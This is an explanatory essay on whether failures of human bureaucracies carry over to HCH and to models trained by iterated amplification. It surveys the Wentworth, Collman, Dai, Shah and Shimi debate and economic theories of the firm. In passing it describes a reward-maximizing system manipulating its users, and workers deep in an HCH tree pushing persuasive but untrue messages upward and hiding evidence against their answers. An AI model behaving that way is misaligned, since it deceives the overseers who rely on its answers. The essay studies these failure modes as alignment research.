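# Do lessons from human organizations apply to idealized HCH or to trained iterated-amplification models?

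## What are HCH and iterated amplification, and why are they compared with human organizations?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. In it, a person answers questions with the help of perfect copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Iterated amplification is a method meant to train a real model to give answers close to those of such a hierarchy. Paul Christiano described HCH in a January 2016 post and later developed the training method with colleagues at OpenAI.

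Both ideas respond to a difficulty in training machine-learning models, which need either examples to copy or a score for what they do. In Go a program can compute the score, and for labelling photographs people can supply the examples. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, that no single person can do or evaluate. The results of a transit design take about ten years to appear, and training on a substitute measure can go badly wrong. For example, a system that maximizes the satisfaction its users report may end up manipulating them.

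The proposal relies on people being able to identify the parts of a task that is too large for them to do alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Someone who could never do this alone may still see that it involves considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The same person can also judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. If people can do both, then perhaps many small judgements can be combined into a judgement about the whole task.

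### HCH, the ideal

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reposting of the 2016 text, introduces a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. In symbols,

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q, when Hugh may put questions to HCH.

The definition refers to itself, so expanding it gives a tree with Hugh at the top, copies of Hugh below him, and more copies below those. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what a person would conclude if they could give a question far more thought than they really can.

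In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth observes that this defines a family of schemes with two parameters, the person *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think. The time *t* includes only a copy's own thinking, not its wait while the copies below it work. Harth notes that it is unknown whether any person's HCH would give superhuman answers with *t* set to an hour. That depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can break hard thinking into small pieces and solve the pieces separately.

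*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how people break tasks down, gives an example in which workers with fifteen minutes each have to calculate 351 × 5019. Suppose the top worker splits this into "What is 300 × 5019?" and "What is 51 × 5019?". Two workers below each see only one of these questions. They return 1,505,700 and 255,969, which the top worker adds to get 1,761,669. Neither of the two needs to know what the product is for or that the other exists. In HCH, all three workers would be the same person, and either of the lower two could split their own question further.

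Some readers of Christiano's post worried that the recursion might never end. Richard Kennaway objected that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the perfect copy of him inside the machine must do the same, and no one ever does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this depends on Hugh's policy. Hugh can answer the questions he is able to answer and divide only those that are too complicated for him. For example, he might respond to a mathematical conjecture by asking for three lemmas that would settle it. The copy who receives the first lemma may ask for three smaller ones, and eventually a copy receives a lemma he can prove directly. The procedure therefore ends, though it is wasteful because the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches.

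If the questions do not get smaller in this way, the definition may not pick out a single HCH. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that a definition that refers to itself may have many solutions, some of them strange. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that in such a case HCH is not unique even for a given person, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

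Estimates of what a tree like this could do are mostly guesswork. Cousin_it proposed a finite tree with ten levels, ten queries per person, and one day of thought each, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it was less optimistic too, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. The arrangement is peculiar because nobody in the tree has enough time to become an expert, even though the tree as a whole has an enormous amount of time.

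Christiano's guess also assumed pointers, which are references to material that a worker can pass on without reading it. They matter because a worker with fifteen minutes cannot read out a list of a million items, let alone sort it. A variant called strong HCH also lets a person send follow-up messages to a copy they have already consulted, or refer other copies to it. Writers often mean strong HCH when they write "HCH".

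### Iterated amplification, the training method

Nobody can run HCH. Iterated amplification builds towards it in rounds. Call the person H and the model at round *n* A[n].

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A[n] answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question. The combination of the person and several calls to the model is Amplify(H, A[n]), and forming it is the amplification step.
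2. The trainers collect many questions together with the answers that Amplify(H, A[n]) gave. They train a new model, A[n+1], to produce those answers directly from the questions, without H and without the subquestions. This is distillation.
3. A[n+1] takes the place of A[n], and the process starts again.

At first the model's answers are random, so H gets no useful help and the model learns only to copy what H can answer alone. Once it can do that, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the next model learns to copy those answers. If H always makes two calls and every copy is exact, A[1] is equivalent to one person, A[2] to three, A[3] to seven, and A[n] to 2ⁿ − 1. Thirty rounds would give the equivalent of about a billion people, while each question would take only the compute needed to run one model.

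However, the copies will not be exact. Distillation error is any difference between the trained model's answers and those that the system it was trained to copy would have given. These errors may grow because each round starts from the previous round's model. Christiano and colleagues write cautiously that, if all goes well, the agent "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H (quotation marks in the original).

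Their implementation differs from the outline above in ways that matter for the comparison with organizations. It updates a single model continuously, with no separate generations. A second model is trained to imitate H's part, choosing subquestions and combining the answers, because asking a person every time would cost too much. The tree is used only to produce training data. The finished model has no internal hierarchy matching the one used in training, and it may have learned shortcuts for solving a problem as a whole where H would have divided it.

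Iterated amplification most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the program chooses each move by a search of 1,600 steps, guided by a network that guesses good moves. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choice, and the improved network then strengthens the next search, so the training target keeps changing. The rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H divides questions and weighs the replies, which in the transit example includes value judgements about cost, risk and who should benefit.

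The distillation step can train the new model by imitation or by reinforcement learning. The 2018 experiments used imitation, in the form of supervised learning, where the model learns to predict the amplified system's answers. In reinforcement learning, the amplified system scores the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards high scores. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need reinforcement learning. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, shows that pure imitation tends towards HCH, because HCH is the fixed point of amplification, the one model that a further round would leave unchanged. Reaching HCH would require unlimited training data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Reinforcement learning tends towards a different limit, in which models that seek approval sit between the people.

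### What a predictor or an optimizer makes of HCH

Christiano had already defined versions of HCH that replace the perfect copy with a real algorithm. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This corresponds to amplification by imitation. For a reinforcement learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is the output A produces when it maximizes the evaluation given by a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. This corresponds to amplification by reinforcement learning. A third version uses a prediction market to make the predictions.

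Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from "P's prediction of HCH", though it is easy to read it that way. The multiplication shows why. Suppose P, asked for 300 × 5019, wrongly predicts 1,505,000. In HCHᴾ the person at the top receives that figure, and P then predicts what a person holding that figure would write, which is 1,760,969. The total is wrong even if this last prediction is flawless. If P were predicting HCH itself, it would predict what the person would write after receiving the correct figure from a perfect copy. P might still get this wrong, but the correct prediction would be 1,761,669.

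Researchers might use HCHᴾ instead of HCH because it supplies data to learn from. They can let a person consult the current version of P and record the person's answers, but nobody can record even one answer from HCH. HCHᴾ will generally make worse predictions than HCH, as Christiano says, but it is easier to implement. He calls these variants "realizable", which is a little generous. Harth describes HCHᴾ as the limit of an endless sequence of learned predictors that begins with a prediction of the unaided person, and each predictor needs its own training run. Researchers can only build some finite stage of that sequence.

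Neither variant can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match that algorithm's abilities, but HCHᴾ probably could not. He thought it was similarly unclear whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgement, since a more guarded person makes the system safer but less capable.

### Three different objects

Arguments about "amplification" often conflate three things. The first is a human-staffed tree, a finite arrangement of real people who pass subquestions down and answers up. The second is HCH. The third is the trained system, which can be either the model that iterated amplification produces or a tree of calls to that model. Each call acts as a learned worker in the role that a person has in HCH.

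| | Human-staffed tree | HCH | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Different real people | One idealized person, copied | Calls to a learned model |
| Size | Finite | Unlimited | Finite, possibly a single call |
| How exact the copies are | Not copies at all | Perfect | Imperfect |
| Can anyone run it? | Yes | No | Yes |

The human-staffed tree only loosely resembles a small HCH. In HCH, a copy's time does not run while it waits for answers. Ought notes that if the organizers of a real tree pause a worker's timer, the worker can keep thinking, so the fifteen-minute limit no longer caps thinking time. Ought prefers to give the task to a new worker when the answers come back, although this loses anything the first worker had in mind and did not write down. Several people may therefore fill one place in the tree in succession. Ought also suggests limiting the tree's size by giving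 each question a budget of calls, part of which a worker can pass down with each subquestion. In Ought's scheme, HCH is the case where that budget is unlimited.

### Why organizations come into it

The inventors of iterated amplification compared it with human organizations from the start, and used the comparison to support the method. The method works only if a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption, and they liken it to organizing a team of people so that it outperforms its members. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to organize than people, for three reasons. First, the collaboration need not be efficient, because ten copies that do 10% better than one still give the next model something to learn from. Second, the copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks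 that nobody knows how to do in parallel. Third, each copy learns only to solve the problem it is given, so there are no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage. Human organizations face all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals by a wide margin, which they take as support for the assumption.

The argument relied heavily on this analogy, but in 2018 there was little other evidence. The experiments in the same paper replaced the person with a hand-written procedure and used puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The paper states that these experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Critics have since used the analogy against HCH, citing what bureaucracies do badly as a reason to expect little from it. It is disputed whether this objection applies to HCH, the trained system or both.

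A person inside HCH has limited time, sees only a small part of the problem, and has to trust answers they cannot fully check. Clerks, engineers and junior scientists have long worked under much the same limits. Both sides of the debate look to firms, government departments and research teams because these are the only large groups of people working under such limits whose successes and failures we have had a long time to observe.

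## Do the lessons apply to HCH, to the trained system, to both or to neither?

Most of the debate took place in two online discussions among alignment researchers, in December 2021 and August 2022. The participants largely agree that big bureaucracies work badly. They disagree about the cause, and the cause determines whether HCH or a trained system would have the same trouble.

### Wentworth: human limits affect both

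John Wentworth takes the hardest line. In *The Plan*, an outline of his research priorities, he predicted that HCH would fail in basically the same ways as real bureaucracies and for the same underlying reasons. He defended this in the comments and again in a post of August 2022. His argument has three premises:

1. Large organizations work badly mainly because people seldom find good new ways to divide a problem, and because outsiders struggle to judge expert work.
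2. These are limits on what people can do, so good intentions do not remove them.
3. The workers in HCH and in a trained system both imitate humans, so they will have the same limits.

Wentworth called the August 2022 post an uncharitable rant. He wrote it to show his intuitions and says his considered opinions are usually kinder.

Wentworth had already argued for the first premise in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. He defines an interface as anything that translates between how a system works and what someone wants from it, and he infers that interfaces are scarce from what people pay for them. Tax accountants, contract lawyers and lobbyists all earn their living by translating between a complicated system and a customer who does not understand it. Specialists inside a company need translation too. Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the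 top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer kept replying that this would push everything else down. They argued for about thirty minutes because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

Neither the designer nor the engineer was hiding anything or pursuing a private aim, so the story supports the second premise well. It supports the third less well, because the two misunderstood each other as a result of learning different trades, whereas everyone in HCH has the same training and vocabulary. Communication could still fail in HCH between a copy who knows the context and a copy who does not. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about amplification, concedes that explaining things is hard even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer, but he thinks it is much harder between different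 people. If he is right, copying removes much of the interface problem but not all of it.

Wentworth's evidence about motives comes from working in and around bureaucracies, where most of the people he met were decent and wanted to help. They did not just follow orders, because no superior can write instructions that cover every case. Junior staff constantly make judgement calls, as judges do when a statute is unclear. He says some bureaucracies already have nearly the same purpose as HCH. Government intelligence services, for example, exist to inform the decisions of the person at the top, and in his experience they are no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies. This is the closest real counterpart to HCH in the debate, but he gives no specific case or measurement.

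One commenter found the first premise plainly false, because groups regularly do what individuals cannot. He pointed to companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Their value when investors cash out rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and nearly all of those worth over $100 million have more than 100 people. Wentworth suspected that the causation runs mostly from value to hiring, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

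Wentworth notes that a hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, but factored cognition requires them to succeed without anyone doing a large share of it. He accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. He asks whether researchers could solve alignment while meeting only subproblems that people can divide without missing anything crucial.

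The record of firms cannot easily settle that question, because firms let people learn the whole job. An engineer who replied to Wentworth described teams of ten whose members constantly explained things to one another, until their knowledge of the project overlapped heavily. He sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and chips, and worked out what users needed, because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. He was sure that the project would collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. Some of the successes of good firms therefore depend on people learning the whole job, which HCH does not allow, so HCH should do worse than those firms in that respect.

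### Collman: the objection fits training better

Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth in the comments on *The Plan*. He attributed much of the friction in a growing bureaucracy to differences in values, assumptions and incentives. Copies of one person share all their unselfish values. In strong HCH, where they can also pass pointers and hold longer exchanges, they could adopt whatever organizational structure they thought best.

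Collman thought that even if Wentworth was right about interfaces, this mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient, and nobody had designed it to be efficient. HCH can devote more than 99% of its effort to finding and correcting its own mistakes, whereas real bureaucracies have to pay for error correction. He pictured HCH working something like science, with many teams trying different approaches, criticizing each other and failing more often than they succeed.

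Collman then asked Wentworth which of two claims he was making. The first was that HCH would tend to be wrong or overconfident however much it checked. The second was that a system trained to approximate HCH would have to trade checking against the cost of training, and that adequate checking would make it too expensive to compete. Collman found the second claim much more plausible, and concluded that the perils of bureaucracy were a better argument against iterated amplification than against HCH.

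Suppose, for illustration, that trainers can make a million calls to the model in one round. If the amplified system uses ten calls of direct work for each answer, they get 100,000 examples to train the next model on. If they add 99 checking calls for every direct call, each answer takes 1,000 calls and they get 1,000 examples. In HCH, calls use up no resources, so nobody has to limit checking.

Collman did not think this made the amount of work unmanageable. The next model learns to give the checked answer in one call, so nobody has to repeat the checks when that model helps in the following round. If checking makes each round take a hundred times as much work, thirty rounds take a hundred times as much work in total. Without distillation, the factor of a hundred could compound at every level of the tree. Distillation saves this work only if the new model has learned the checked answers,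 and Collman granted that distillation has its own problems.

Wentworth replied that the limit was capability, and that free labour would not remove it. Suppose Hugh, the person in HCH, cannot tell real expertise from "prestigious fakery" in some field. He could ask for help in choosing an expert, but then he has to judge whether the helper can tell the difference, and he probably lacks the knowledge for that too. Similarly, if his wording of the original question fails to convey what he wants, nobody below him can correct it. The extra checking also depends on Hugh, who has to decide to do it and work out which checks would be useful.

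Collman would have the person at the top forward a hard question unchanged to many teams instead of dividing it straight away. Workers would ask about ambiguities at every step, with pointers back to the context. He also assumed that a hand-picked team with good tools would replace the single person. Wentworth answered that software companies constantly run into trouble even when the boss explains the whole problem without dividing it, because the staff still misunderstand the goal and solve the wrong problem. He also complained that defenders of HCH meet each new difficulty by saying that the humans can just do whatever would fix it, which implies a long unwritten list of things the humans have to get right. Collman accepted that there was such a list, but said that if anyone could write it out in advance, the system would hardly need a human. He was fairly confident that a good team, given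 a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH, would find the solutions people had already thought of, or better ones.

Wentworth said that this was roughly where they disagreed. He argued that watching HCH at work would not reveal whether it was asking the right questions, because someone who does not know the right questions cannot notice that one is missing.

This is a strong argument, but it hardly depends on bureaucracies. Wentworth notes that it applies equally to one person thinking alone, who has no better alternative. It shows that nobody can rely on HCH to correct faults that Hugh would never notice, but not that HCH would do worse than Hugh would if he had a very long time to think. To show that, Wentworth also needs the claim that people lose things when they divide up work, which is where the evidence from organizations matters. The argument is also weaker where Hugh can check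 an answer without being an expert. For example, he can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third without knowing how anyone found them.

An inability to delegate some judgements would limit both HCH and the trained system, but a solution that relies on unlimited checking would help only HCH. Collman acknowledged that most of the arrangements he would try first in HCH are too elaborate to be practical in iterated amplification, and he was less sure of his case there. Even for HCH, he did not promise an answer to every question, but he saw no strong reason to expect wrong answers rather than an admission of its limits and some helpful suggestions.

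### Dai and Shah: organizations differ too much from either

Wei Dai is sceptical of HCH for several reasons, but he thought that Wentworth's August 2022 post relied too heavily on intuitions about existing institutions. He noted that, unlike in HCH, the people in real institutions have different interests and values, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so institutions have to economize on them. Firms may be short of people who can coordinate others, but it is unclear why HCH would be, since it can add more of them for free.

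Dai gave weight to conflicting interests mainly because economic models of the firm attribute most inefficiency to them. Outside the AI debate, *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) also describes an organization's behaviour as the combined result of sub-agents with conflicting plans and goals, and uses this to explain why organizations can change their goals so quickly. A tree of copies of one person would not have that source of instability.

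Wentworth thought that differing interests mattered little in practice. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who seemed to want the same thing and were not scheming for credit, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. On cost, he would expect coordinators to take up the largest share of institutions' budgets if a shortage of them were holding institutions back. They usually do not, which suggested to him that additional coordinators soon stop being much use. He acknowledged that managers, who make the hiring decisions, may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence. He also gave Dai's point about cost some weight, because particularly good coordinators are extremely expensive.

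The start-ups are the most useful evidence in this exchange because they come close to having common goals, one of the two features that Dai says firms lack. They still lack the second, free labour, and no institution has ever combined the two. So observation cannot show why the two together would still not be enough, which is what Dai asked. The evidence is also limited to one man's recollection of a few small companies.

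Dai also asked Wentworth for an example of how institutional problems could arise in HCH. Wentworth described a mechanism that needs no conflict of interest or bad intent. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and instead sends back a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, along with an argument. If the worker above finds the argument compelling, he passes the message on. In an exponentially large tree, many workers will send such messages, and those higher up must choose which to forward. The messages that reach the top are the ones people are most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are true. Wentworth added that people tend to reflexively hide evidence against their own answers. Copies of people would do the same, and one-sided answers would probably travel further up the tree.

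Making the copies more exact would not help, since an argument that fools Hugh is likely to fool his copies too. But it is hard to say how serious the danger is. Wentworth supposed that a nontrivial fraction of workers would produce such messages, but did not estimate the fraction. He thought copies of himself would watch for them, though he was not confident and was much more pessimistic about most other people.

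Shah agreed with Dai and gave a longer list of differences. The first was that the staff of a typical bureaucracy do not seem at all devoted to its official goals. Wentworth asked why imitated humans would be any better. Shah replied that he had in mind an AI system with roughly human competence at the task, trained on demonstrations of it or on human preferences and hopefully free of other human desires, rather than an imitation of a whole person. He considered how to obtain such a system a separate question from whether bureaucracies work, and he called distillation "the hard part".

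Keeping the two questions apart is reasonable, but it means that this reason for optimism applies only once someone has solved the training problem. It does not apply to HCH, whose workers are whole people by definition. For workers who do have human desires, Shah relied on the weaker point that identical copies would have less politics.

His next difference holds for both systems. Working out a sophisticated way of cooperating takes the same effort whether one copy or a billion will use it, because the same model fills every place. A firm has to teach each employee separately, but in HCH, Hugh could learn the protocol before anyone copied him. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that if so much depended on it, proposals should make it more central and researchers should be testing prepared protocols on people now. He credited Ought with some work of that kind. Shah had looked at the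 results of an Ought experiment in which people passed a programming problem down a line, with a few minutes each. He thought they could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

Shah also pointed to size. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) members. He thought the approximation would probably be bad, but that a bureaucracy that large could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost anything by supposing that it behaves differently at an enormous scale. Shah conceded that size helps only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the smaller one before it. He expected this because of the other differences on his list and because he thinks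 well of small human teams, so size is not an independent reason for optimism.

Wentworth observes that a business owner working with a lawyer usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. People have had centuries and strong financial incentives to close that gap. Shah hoped that 2¹⁰⁰ copies of an owner who knows no law might draft a contract as good as the expert's. Firms are evidence that the gap exists, but none has been anywhere near large enough to test whether it would close at that size.

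The last item on Shah's list was outside interference. Outsiders notice large organizations and force rules on them that small teams can ignore, and he presumed that this would not happen to alignment methods. Another participant suggested that requiring a model to keep its reasoning transparent might be such a rule. Shah was unsure, but he expected trainers to take more care over their feedback than outsiders take when they impose rules on bureaucracies.

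Shah and Wentworth both ended up relying on intuitions about copies of themselves. Shah imagined a coalition of his copies with time to develop a protocol, and thought it would do far better than he could alone. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would do very well, but that a whole tree of them would decline to take part. He also suspected that most people believe a bureaucracy made of themselves would outperform real ones, and that most who believe this are wrong. He acknowledged that this suspicion counts against his own intuition as much as Shah's.

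### Shimi: it depends on what HCH is for

Adam Shimi, who applies the philosophy of science to alignment research, thinks discussions of HCH become confusing because people use the idea for different purposes, of which he distinguishes three.

HCH can serve as a definition of a person's considered or enlightened judgement. The right tests of that definition are whether it is simple and whether it agrees with our clearer intuitions, such as that this judgement should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information. Shimi cites a relevant challenge from Collman, who argued that a judge who cares about the world may reward an answer to a more important question than the one at hand. In HCH, an altruistic Hugh might likewise answer a trivial question with a treatment for cancer, which would be valuable but would not be his considered judgement on the question.

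HCH is a definition of Hugh's considered judgement, so the slowness and expense of firms don't count against it, but other facts about firms could. For example, if people who divide up a question regularly forget why it was asked, Hugh's copies would too, and their answer would not be what anyone means by his considered judgement.

Defenders often compare HCH to one person thinking for a very long time. One defender uses the example of choosing where to buy a house. A person with plenty of time would visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, and a person with many clones could send one to assess each feature of each neighbourhood. Wentworth objected that this comparison assumes the problem can be divided. House-hunting divides fairly well, since one clone can judge how safe a neighbourhood is while another looks up prices. Shah replied that the comparison need not be literally true.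 He said it is enough for AI safety that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert.

Shimi's second purpose for HCH is to serve as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than an ideal and less concrete than a training method. He contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what a person would want if they knew all the facts and had considered every option. This gives a target but no structure for reaching it. Researchers who treat HCH as an intermediate scheme assume that its answers are the ones they want, and ask how to approximate them and what resources that would take. Evidence from firms matters most here, because it concerns what people with limited time can achieve together and how much effort they put into coordination. Shimi puts Ought's experiments in this category. He warns against using them to judge whether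 HCH is aligned, because the experiments are based on the assumption that it is.

The remaining use of HCH is as a model of computation. Theorists replace the person with a formal component, such as any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, and ask which problems the tree could solve. Shimi's example is Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction, a formal account of how to hold sensible beliefs about mathematical claims before proving them. Nothing that happens in a firm could refute a theorem about this model, but it can't show that Hugh would behave like the component. One commenter on Wentworth's post applied a formal result to people when he argued that an arbitrarily large bureaucracy works because it can simulate any computer. It can if every clerk follows the right program, but Wentworth doubts that people facing an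 open question would come up with that program.

### From organization to trained system, link by link

Anyone who argues from firms to a trained system by way of HCH makes three separate inferences, and each one changes something the evidence might depend on.

| | Organization | Human-staffed tree | HCH | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' goals | Partly in conflict | Different people's, but with less at stake | Shared | Whatever training produced |
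| Who knows the whole task | Often several people | Nobody for long | Nobody for long | Possibly the model |
| Cost of more checking | Wages | Wages | None | Compute and training data |
| Source of mistakes | Many different people | Many different people | One person, copied | Imitated human mistakes and distillation error |

In a tree staffed by humans, workers who each answer one short question have no promotion to compete for and no department to defend. They also have no meetings, no apprenticeship and no years of working together. Failures caused by career incentives should therefore shrink, while failures in handing over work should get worse, as the engineer with the laser problems would expect. Researchers can test this because they can run such a tree.

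Nobody can test whether lessons from a human-staffed tree carry over to HCH. Dai's two differences and Collman's unlimited checking both matter here, because perfect copies have no conflicting values and free labour puts no limit on review. Lessons about politics and budgets therefore lose most of their force, but lessons about narrow context and about judging work one does not understand keep their force. In a firm, a colleague may catch a mistake because she thinks differently. Copying removes that benefit unless a varied team replaces Hugh, as Collman proposes.

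Trained systems, like human organizations but unlike idealized HCH, face scarcity and unreliable workers, because trainers have a budget and the model's answers contain distillation error. A trainer deciding how many calls to spend on checking each example faces much the same choice as a manager deciding how many hours to spend on review. Evidence from firms about that choice can therefore apply directly to trained systems, without first being applied to HCH. Showing that HCH avoids some failure of bureaucracies does not show that the trained system avoids it too, particularly if HCH avoids it only because it has unlimited labour.

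But the same step also removes the human workers, which weakens Wentworth's third premise. After the first round, the model is copying a person who has had help. A commenter on his August 2022 post argued that workers in later rounds should be much more capable than those in the first, because each generation learns from the output of a whole tree. On that view, a worker in the twentieth round is more like a department that replies in a single step than like a clerk. The argument assumes that every round improves on the last, which is the point in dispute.

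A trained model's mistakes may also be unfamiliar, a worry Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised about inexact imitation. Managers design their reviews around long experience of how people go wrong. Trainers can borrow a firm's rule about how much to check, but they cannot assume that a review designed to catch a clerk's mistakes will catch a model's.

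## Which organizational failures remain when everyone shares the same goal?

A failure found in firms carries over to a tree of cooperative copies only if its cause does too. Some failures arise because people in an organization want different things. Others would arise even if everyone agreed about everything, because each person can read, remember and understand only so much.

### Failures that need conflicting interests

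The conflict economists have studied most is the principal-agent problem, in which one person works for another who cannot fully observe the work. Suppose a task is worth $100 to an employer and requires effort that an employee would need $30 to make up for. If the employer pays $50 whether or not the employee makes the effort, the employee is better off not making it, and together they miss out on a gain of $70. The employer can try to prevent this with bonuses or inspections, but these cost money.

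The problem disappears if the employee cares about the result as much as the employer does. Both then count the same gain of 100 and cost of 30, so the employee does the work without bonuses or inspections.

Two identical people can have the same preferences and still conflict, for example when each wants the only corner office for himself. HCH has no offices or salaries to fight over, but a copy of Hugh who receives a dull question might still prefer to daydream. Shared goals remove the principal-agent problem only if Hugh cares more about the answer than about his own comfort for the next hour.

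Credit and blame get distorted for a similar reason. People have a reason to exaggerate their part in a project that succeeds and to blame someone else for one that fails. Whoever runs the organization then promotes the wrong people and fixes the wrong things. Copies with nothing to gain from credit have no reason to lie about it. But even with a shared goal, they may fail to work out which of many steps went wrong.

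Conflicting preferences can also make a group inconsistent, even when nobody lies or shirks. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* compares this problem to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule meeting a few reasonable conditions can always turn individuals' consistent rankings into a consistent group ranking. The problem does not arise among copies, because they all have the same ranking and the group can adopt it.

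The same essay describes how a government forms its view of an international crisis by merging assessments from intelligence, military and trade specialists, who use different methods. Copies of one person would share a method, but each would have read different documents, and merging what they had learned would still take work.

### Economic models without conflict

Several well-known economic theories of the firm do not depend on people having different interests. Wei Dai claimed in the forum debate that all such theories do, and that most of the inefficiencies they describe would vanish without that assumption.

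Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner described the oldest of these failures in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group of people who all want the same result but know different things and act separately. They work out the best rule for each member to follow, given what that member will know, and how much the team would gain from more communication.

For example, suppose two clerks at a charity work in different towns and share one truck. Each town is flooded half the time, independently of the other. Each clerk must decide whether to call the truck knowing only whether their own town is flooded. If one clerk calls, the truck goes to that town, but if both call, it gets stuck and helps nobody. Someone who had both reports could send the truck to a flooded town whenever there was one, which is ¾ of the time. No rule the clerks agree on beforehand can do this more than ½ of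 the time. If both call whenever they see a flood, the truck gets stuck ¼ of the time. If only one of them is ever allowed to call, the truck misses every flood in the other town. The clerks lose a third of the possible benefit even though they are honest, competent and want the same thing.

Radner later studied how long a group takes to combine information. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) treats managers as processors who need a fixed amount of time to read each item and add it to a running total. If *N* numbers divide evenly among *P* clerks, and *P* is a power of two, the shortest possible time is

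*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*.

If eight clerks add 40 numbers and each takes one minute to read a number, they spend five minutes adding five numbers each. They then combine their totals in pairs until one total remains, which takes three more minutes. The whole job takes eight minutes, compared with 40 for one clerk. But extra clerks help less and less, and adding a million numbers takes at least 21 minutes however many clerks there are.

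This delay matters in a human-staffed tree and in a trained system where one call must wait for another, but not in HCH, where waiting does not count toward a copy's time limit. Radner's clerks also have an unusually convenient task, since each subtotal contains everything the next clerk needs. In contrast, a ministry that receives only a steel mill's total tonnage cannot tell how much of each kind of steel the mill produced, so it cannot answer a top-level question that depends on that breakdown.

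In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont model a firm whose workers all want it to process information efficiently. Workers become faster at handling a type of information the more often they handle it, so the firm gains by letting each one specialize. But a specialist's findings are of no use until someone else has spent time reading the report. The best arrangement is often a pyramid in which each worker reports to one superior.

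A tree of copies gains less from dividing up work than a firm whose workers specialize. Someone still has to read the reports, but no copy gets faster through practice, because each starts afresh with a single question. Hugh could practise some skills before anyone copied him, but not thousands of different trades.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains management layers by the cost of learning. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to experts, who pass the rarest to better experts. If workers solve a fraction *F* of their problems, and answering a question takes an expert a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on each problem, one expert can support 1/(*h*(1 − *F*)) workers. With *F* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2, one expert can support 50 workers. If the workers learn less and solve only 80% of their problems,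 the number falls to 25.

In Garicano's model, a firm gains from hierarchy because people higher up know things that people below them do not. In HCH every copy knows the same things, so a copy that cannot solve a problem may get more time by passing it on, but it cannot reach anyone with more training. Copying therefore removes one of the main reasons real hierarchies work.

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), examine organizations whose members sometimes misjudge projects. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and reviewers err independently. With two reviewers, a project needs both approvals in what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, but only one in a polyarchy.

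| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 0.8² = 64% | 0.3² = 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |

The hierarchy approves fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but rejects more good ones. Which is better depends on how many projects are good and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Good intentions do not prevent either kind, because the reviewers are already trying to judge correctly. The figures assume that reviewers make errors independently, which may not be true of copies of one person.

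### Does Dai's claim hold up?

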